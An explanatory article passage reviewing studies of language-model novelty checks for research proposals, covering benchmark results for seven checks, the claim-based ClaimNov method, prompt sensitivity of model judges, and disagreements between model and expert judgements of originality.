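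A novelty check could fail on Tanaka's experiment at any of these steps. A search for "bumblebees" and "traffic noise" would probably miss an article about hoverflies and wind turbines. If the search did find the article, the abstract might not mention that the loudspeakers were buried or that noisy and silent days alternated. Even with all the details, the model might decide that using a different insect made the method new.

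A novelty check that allows less similarity to earlier work will reject more copies, but also more new ideas that merely resemble that work, so a test of the check needs both copies and original ideas.

### Seven checks and 1,060 proposals

Liu and colleagues built such a test from four sets of proposals. For the copies, they took 100 papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2026 and had Sonnet 4.6 disguise each one as a new proposal in four ways. These ranged from changing only the voice of the text to starting from a different theory and replacing exact numbers with general statements. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a disguised proposal could also appear in the original. Each check received a disguised proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers, with the original either included or removed.

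The researchers took 400 original ideas from the 407 proposals that later papers had partly realised. Another 160 proposals came from older conference submissions in which a reviewer had disputed one contribution and named the paper that already contained it. The last 100 were hybrids, each made by adding a published contribution to one of the original ideas.

Seven existing checks took part. All but ARC, which compares wording, used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

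| Check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected after the original was removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si et al. | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The check by Si et al. rejected every copy, but it also rejected 94% of the same proposals after the original was removed, so it was rejecting nearly everything. ARC caught only 22% of the copies, which fits the finding that plagiarism software is poor at catching ideas copied in new words.

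Liu and colleagues conclude that checks which reject the most old work also tend to reject the most ideas that researchers later pursued. This is true across all seven checks, mainly because ARC and ScholarEval rejected little of either. The other five caught most copies and showed no such trade-off. Of these, ResearchAgent caught the fewest copies and wrongly rejected original ideas most often, while CoI-Agent caught 97% of copies and rejected few original ideas. A developer can therefore improve a check in ways other than making it stricter or more lenient.

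The results for ResearchAgent and ScholarEval also depend on which scores Liu and colleagues counted as a pass, because neither tool gives a verdict of "new" or "not new".

### Judging one claim at a time

Liu and colleagues also built their own check, ClaimNov, which compares the individual claims in a proposal with those in earlier papers. A small language model first extracts the main contributions, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. The student's proposal might contain a problem claim (that colonies may get used to traffic noise) and a method claim (about the loudspeakers and cameras).

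ClaimNov has already extracted claims from the abstracts of the papers in the pool. For each claim in the proposal, it retrieves the claims of the same type that are closest in meaning, at most one per paper. In this test it retrieved ten claims from the small pools and about 35 from the large ones.

The small model then rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the proposed one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). ClaimNov converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest and combines them, giving each match half the weight of the one before:

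coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Here e₁ is the rating of the best match, e₂ of the second best, and so on. The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage.

A serious weakness of this score is that it can be the same for a method that somebody has published in full and one that resembles ten others without matching any of them. Suppose that Tanaka's paper fully covers the student's method and the other nine papers are unrelated to it. The top of the fraction is then 1 and the bottom is just under 2, so the coverage is about 0.5. If instead all ten papers cover the method only partly, each with a rating of 3, every converted rating is 0.5 and the coverage is again 0.5.

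The next step combines the claims into a score for the whole proposal, with a weight of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources. If ten papers share only a general topic with the student's problem claim, its coverage is 0.25. With a coverage of 0.5 for the copied method, the novelty of her proposal is

1 − (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67

If her method were unrelated to any earlier work, the score would be 0.83. A wholly copied method therefore lowers the score by only 0.17. Liu and colleagues chose the weights to suit AI research and say that other fields may need different ones.

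For these reasons, the score alone should not decide. In the last step, a stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, reads the list of claims, the matching claims with their ratings, and the abstracts they came from, then passes or rejects the proposal. If it rejects the proposal, it names the earlier paper and the claims that paper covers. Because it has the individual ratings, it can detect a copy from a single 5 for a match with Tanaka's work, even when the average hides it.

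ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised copies (97%) and only 1.5% of the later-realised ideas. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the closest abstracts without the claims and ratings, it rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas. Even without its final judge, ClaimNov rejected 349 copies and 1.8% of the later-realised ideas. CoI-Agent did about as well as ClaimNov once the researchers accounted for many proposals coming from the same papers. However, ClaimNov's final judgement cost about one cent per proposal, while CoI-Agent's check cost four cents.

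### Copies that the search has to find

The 97% does not include the difficulty of searching, because Liu and colleagues had planted the copied paper in a pool of at most 20. In practice a check first has to find that paper among millions. Let r be the probability that it does. ClaimNov rejected about 5% of the disguised proposals even when the original was missing, so

share of copies rejected ≈ 0.97 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

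In the test of search recall across computer science described earlier, the best model found about 65% of the relevant papers on average. With r at 0.65, ClaimNov would reject about 65% of copies. If the search found only 40%, ClaimNov would reject about 42%. Copies from another field, or from papers that use other terms, would be even harder to find.

Deliberately disguised copies may also be easier to recognise than copies that models produce by accident. Liu and colleagues also tested proposals that one model generated freely and another matched to a single paper in the pool. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of these, while the judge that read abstracts without the claims rejected 55%. The labels are less reliable here, so some of the proposals that ClaimNov passed may have been new. But if most of the labels are right, ClaimNov's caution in rejecting proposals protects original ideas at the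 risk of passing many old ones.

ClaimNov is designed to keep proposals that are only partly new. It passed 91 of the 100 hybrid proposals, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. It was much worse at identifying the borrowed part. It ranked the paper that the added contribution came from first for only 25 hybrids, and it passed only 18 of those. An ordinary keyword search using the whole proposal as the query ranked the right paper first for 74. When the researchers combined ClaimNov's verdicts with the keyword ranking, 67 hybrids passed with the right paper ranked first.

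A student with a partly borrowed idea may therefore learn more from a simple search than from a careful verdict. The search works best when the proposal and the earlier paper use similar words. For the 160 older submissions, where a human reviewer had pointed out the earlier paper, the same keyword search ranked that paper first in only 26% of cases, and a search by meaning did so in 37%.

The test covers only AI research in English. Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the disguises and the original ideas, and a model may treat its own writing differently from writing by others.

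### Small changes to the instructions

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found much less reason to trust these judges. They collected ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. It counted as less novel if the reverse was true. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas in a single step without access to the literature, and assumed that each was less novel than the top-rated human idea it was paired with.

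Six models judged the ideas, either one at a time or in pairs. In one version of the paired test, the prompt said that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked the model which was which. Another version didn't mention reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. This change altered GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a generated idea. Its accuracy was below 50% when the prompt didn't mention reviewers and 52.6 percentage points higher when it did.

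If two verdicts on the same pair conflict, at least one must be wrong, so this result does not depend on the researchers' labels. Some verdicts may have changed from a choice to a tie, which the researchers counted as a failure. They also rewrote all the ideas in a common format, in case the models were reacting to style. The verdicts then became even less stable, and some changes of wording altered more than two thirds of them.

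The effect of a change was hard to predict. The table shows how well each model classified single ideas when half of the ideas in the test were generated. The scores are out of 100 and weight novel and less novel ideas equally.

| Judge | Standard prompt | With five related abstracts | Without a warning against trivial novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 70.3 |
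| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |

Removing the warning helped Sonnet 4.5 by almost 13 points and hurt Opus 4.5 by eight. So a prompt that works for one model may fail with its next version.

Retrieved papers made little difference to most models. In the paired tests they helped more in some cases, but never by more than 16 points. To see whether better searching would help, the researchers gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited web searches. It scored 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with only five abstracts, at ten times the cost. Two purpose-built checks, including the one from AI Scientist, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

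Retrieved papers can make an idea look more or less novel than it is. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, a model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing concepts. In another, the model first recognised an idea as a broad mixture of known parts, then called it novel because no retrieved paper contained the whole mixture.

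The labels are open to some doubt. The human ideas that counted as novel came from highly rated papers, so a model could score well by recognising good research in general. As a partial check on the generated ideas, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing which idea was which. The professor preferred the human idea every time. But a single expert can't confirm the labels for the whole set, and the assumption behind them is weaker for ideas from more capable models.

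This unstable performance is compatible with ClaimNov's good results because the judges had different tasks. ClaimNov's judge was given a particular paper and decided whether it already contained the proposal. The judges in the second study decided whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference, which is a matter of degree. Sternlicht and colleagues did not test ClaimNov, so it is unknown how much its verdicts would change with its wording.

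Developers often use such judges to show that a new system has more original ideas than an old one. When the researchers compared ideas from stronger and weaker models of the same family, changing the judge's prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's win rate shifted by up to 29 percentage points. A reported novelty gain smaller than that may come from the judge's instructions rather than the ideas.

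### Where model judges and experts disagree

A judge can also be consistent and still disagree with experts. Sinhahajari and colleagues tested this with research questions, which are easier to judge than full proposals because they involve no method. In 50 cases, two experts chose the less obvious of two questions, one that real authors had pursued and the best of five by GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. Two language models judged the same cases.

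| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and the two models in 52%. Agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% to 40%. The test design may partly explain the models' preference for GPT-5.5, because their own scores probably determined which of its five questions was "best". The experts may also have recognised some of the authors' questions, which came from highly cited papers. Even so, the gap between 8% and 78% is too large to dismiss.

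The way the questions were presented also affected the result. When the two models scored each question separately, both preferred a GPT-5.5 question to the authors' in 27% of all benchmark cases. When they compared the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49%.

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but stayed too close to the papers they came from. A program that measures similarity in meaning would not have detected this, because by that measure the authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than the models' were. Sinhahajari and colleagues suspect that model judges reward questions for using the language of research gaps.

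Models also have difficulty using a grading scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested several on RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas that experts had graded from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models gave mostly 3s and 4s and were wrong by about one grade on average. The best model scored 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives each grade equal weight. Random guessing would score 20 if all five grades were equally common.

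Models do better on the same ideas when they only have to rank them. Zyskind asked six frontier systems to grade the ideas for novelty. When reviewers had graded one idea high and another low, the systems' grades put the two in the same order about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Across 18 models, the more capable ones did better. A grade from such a system might help a student decide which of her ideas to examine first, but it is wrong too often to settle whether any of them is new.

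The systems' ordinary answers about whether anyone had studied an idea ranked the pairs correctly only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is partly because the test is old. Many of the ideas have since become published papers, and the systems recognised 55% of them, especially the highly rated ones. When they recognised an idea, they were more likely to say it had been studied, even though the question referred to a date before the paper came out.

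### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A novelty check can reach the correct verdict without finding the relevant paper. AI Scientist v1 rejected all 380 disguised copies in the audit by Liu and colleagues. It could name up to three papers for each copy, but in 88 cases it did not name the paper that had been copied. A researcher who received one of these rejections would look up the wrong papers, see that they differ from her idea, and perhaps conclude that the check was mistaken.

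A novelty check can also name the right paper without basing its verdict on it. The check by Si et al. named the copied paper in 379 of 380 cases, but it rejected nearly all the same proposals when that paper was missing, so the paper can't have decided the verdict. Removing the supposed evidence and rerunning the check is therefore a better test of its reasons than reading its explanation.

*Think-Probe-Respond* reports that models' explanations for their novelty grades are often close to human reasoning, but the grades differ from those of experts. A sensible discussion of earlier work is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying grade is right.

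*RINI* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a claim of novelty goes further than its evidence. One judge reads only the claim and rates how much novelty it asserts. A second judge also reads an earlier paper and rates the strongest claim someone could honestly make given that paper. If the student wrote that her method was entirely new, the first rating would be high, but the second should be much lower if the judge has Tanaka's paper. The comparison covers only the paper shown, so a claim can pass even if another paper makes it false.

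*NoveltyScope* (2026) tries to prevent unsupported verdicts by giving two agents opposing roles. A "prosecutor" collects evidence that a paper's contribution is old, a "defender" argues that it is new, and a third agent assigns the score. The defender may not treat a failed search as evidence of novelty and has to point to a specific difference from earlier work. These rules address a mistake that novelty checks can easily make, but they can't make up for an earlier paper that the search missed.

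### What should count as new?

Most research combines known parts, so a check that rejected every proposal with an old part would reject most research. Liu and colleagues tried a similar rule, changing ClaimNov to reject a proposal if earlier work appeared to cover any one of its central claims. It then caught every disguised copy, but it also rejected 56.8% of the ideas that researchers later pursued.

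Accepting every new combination would be just as unhelpful, because almost any two methods can be joined in a way that nobody has tried. The instructions in *TIGER* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, fall between these extremes. Under them, separate studies of A and B do not show that anybody has compared the two, but a bare promise to combine two tools is not a contribution, and neither is an old idea under a new name. The proposal has to differ in substance from the closest earlier work, for example in its question, its mechanism or the evidence it would collect.

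*rTaste* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with four labels. A proposed experiment is "equivalent" if a paper already reports it or answers the same question in the same way, and the judge has to name that paper. It is a "close variant" if earlier work differs only in details and largely settles the question. Otherwise it is "distinct", or "unknown" if the judge can't tell. The labels were written for AI research, where changing the dataset is usually a detail. In ecology, replacing hoverflies with bumblebees could be a detail or the main purpose of the experiment, depending on whether there is reason to expect the two insects to react differently.

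The student's project would apply Tanaka's method to an open question. The experts who looked for copying would object if the proposal presented the method as original, while ClaimNov would probably pass it because the question is open. Both judgements would be reasonable. If the check identified Tanaka's paper, the student could keep the project unchanged, cite Tanaka for the method and claim only the question as new.
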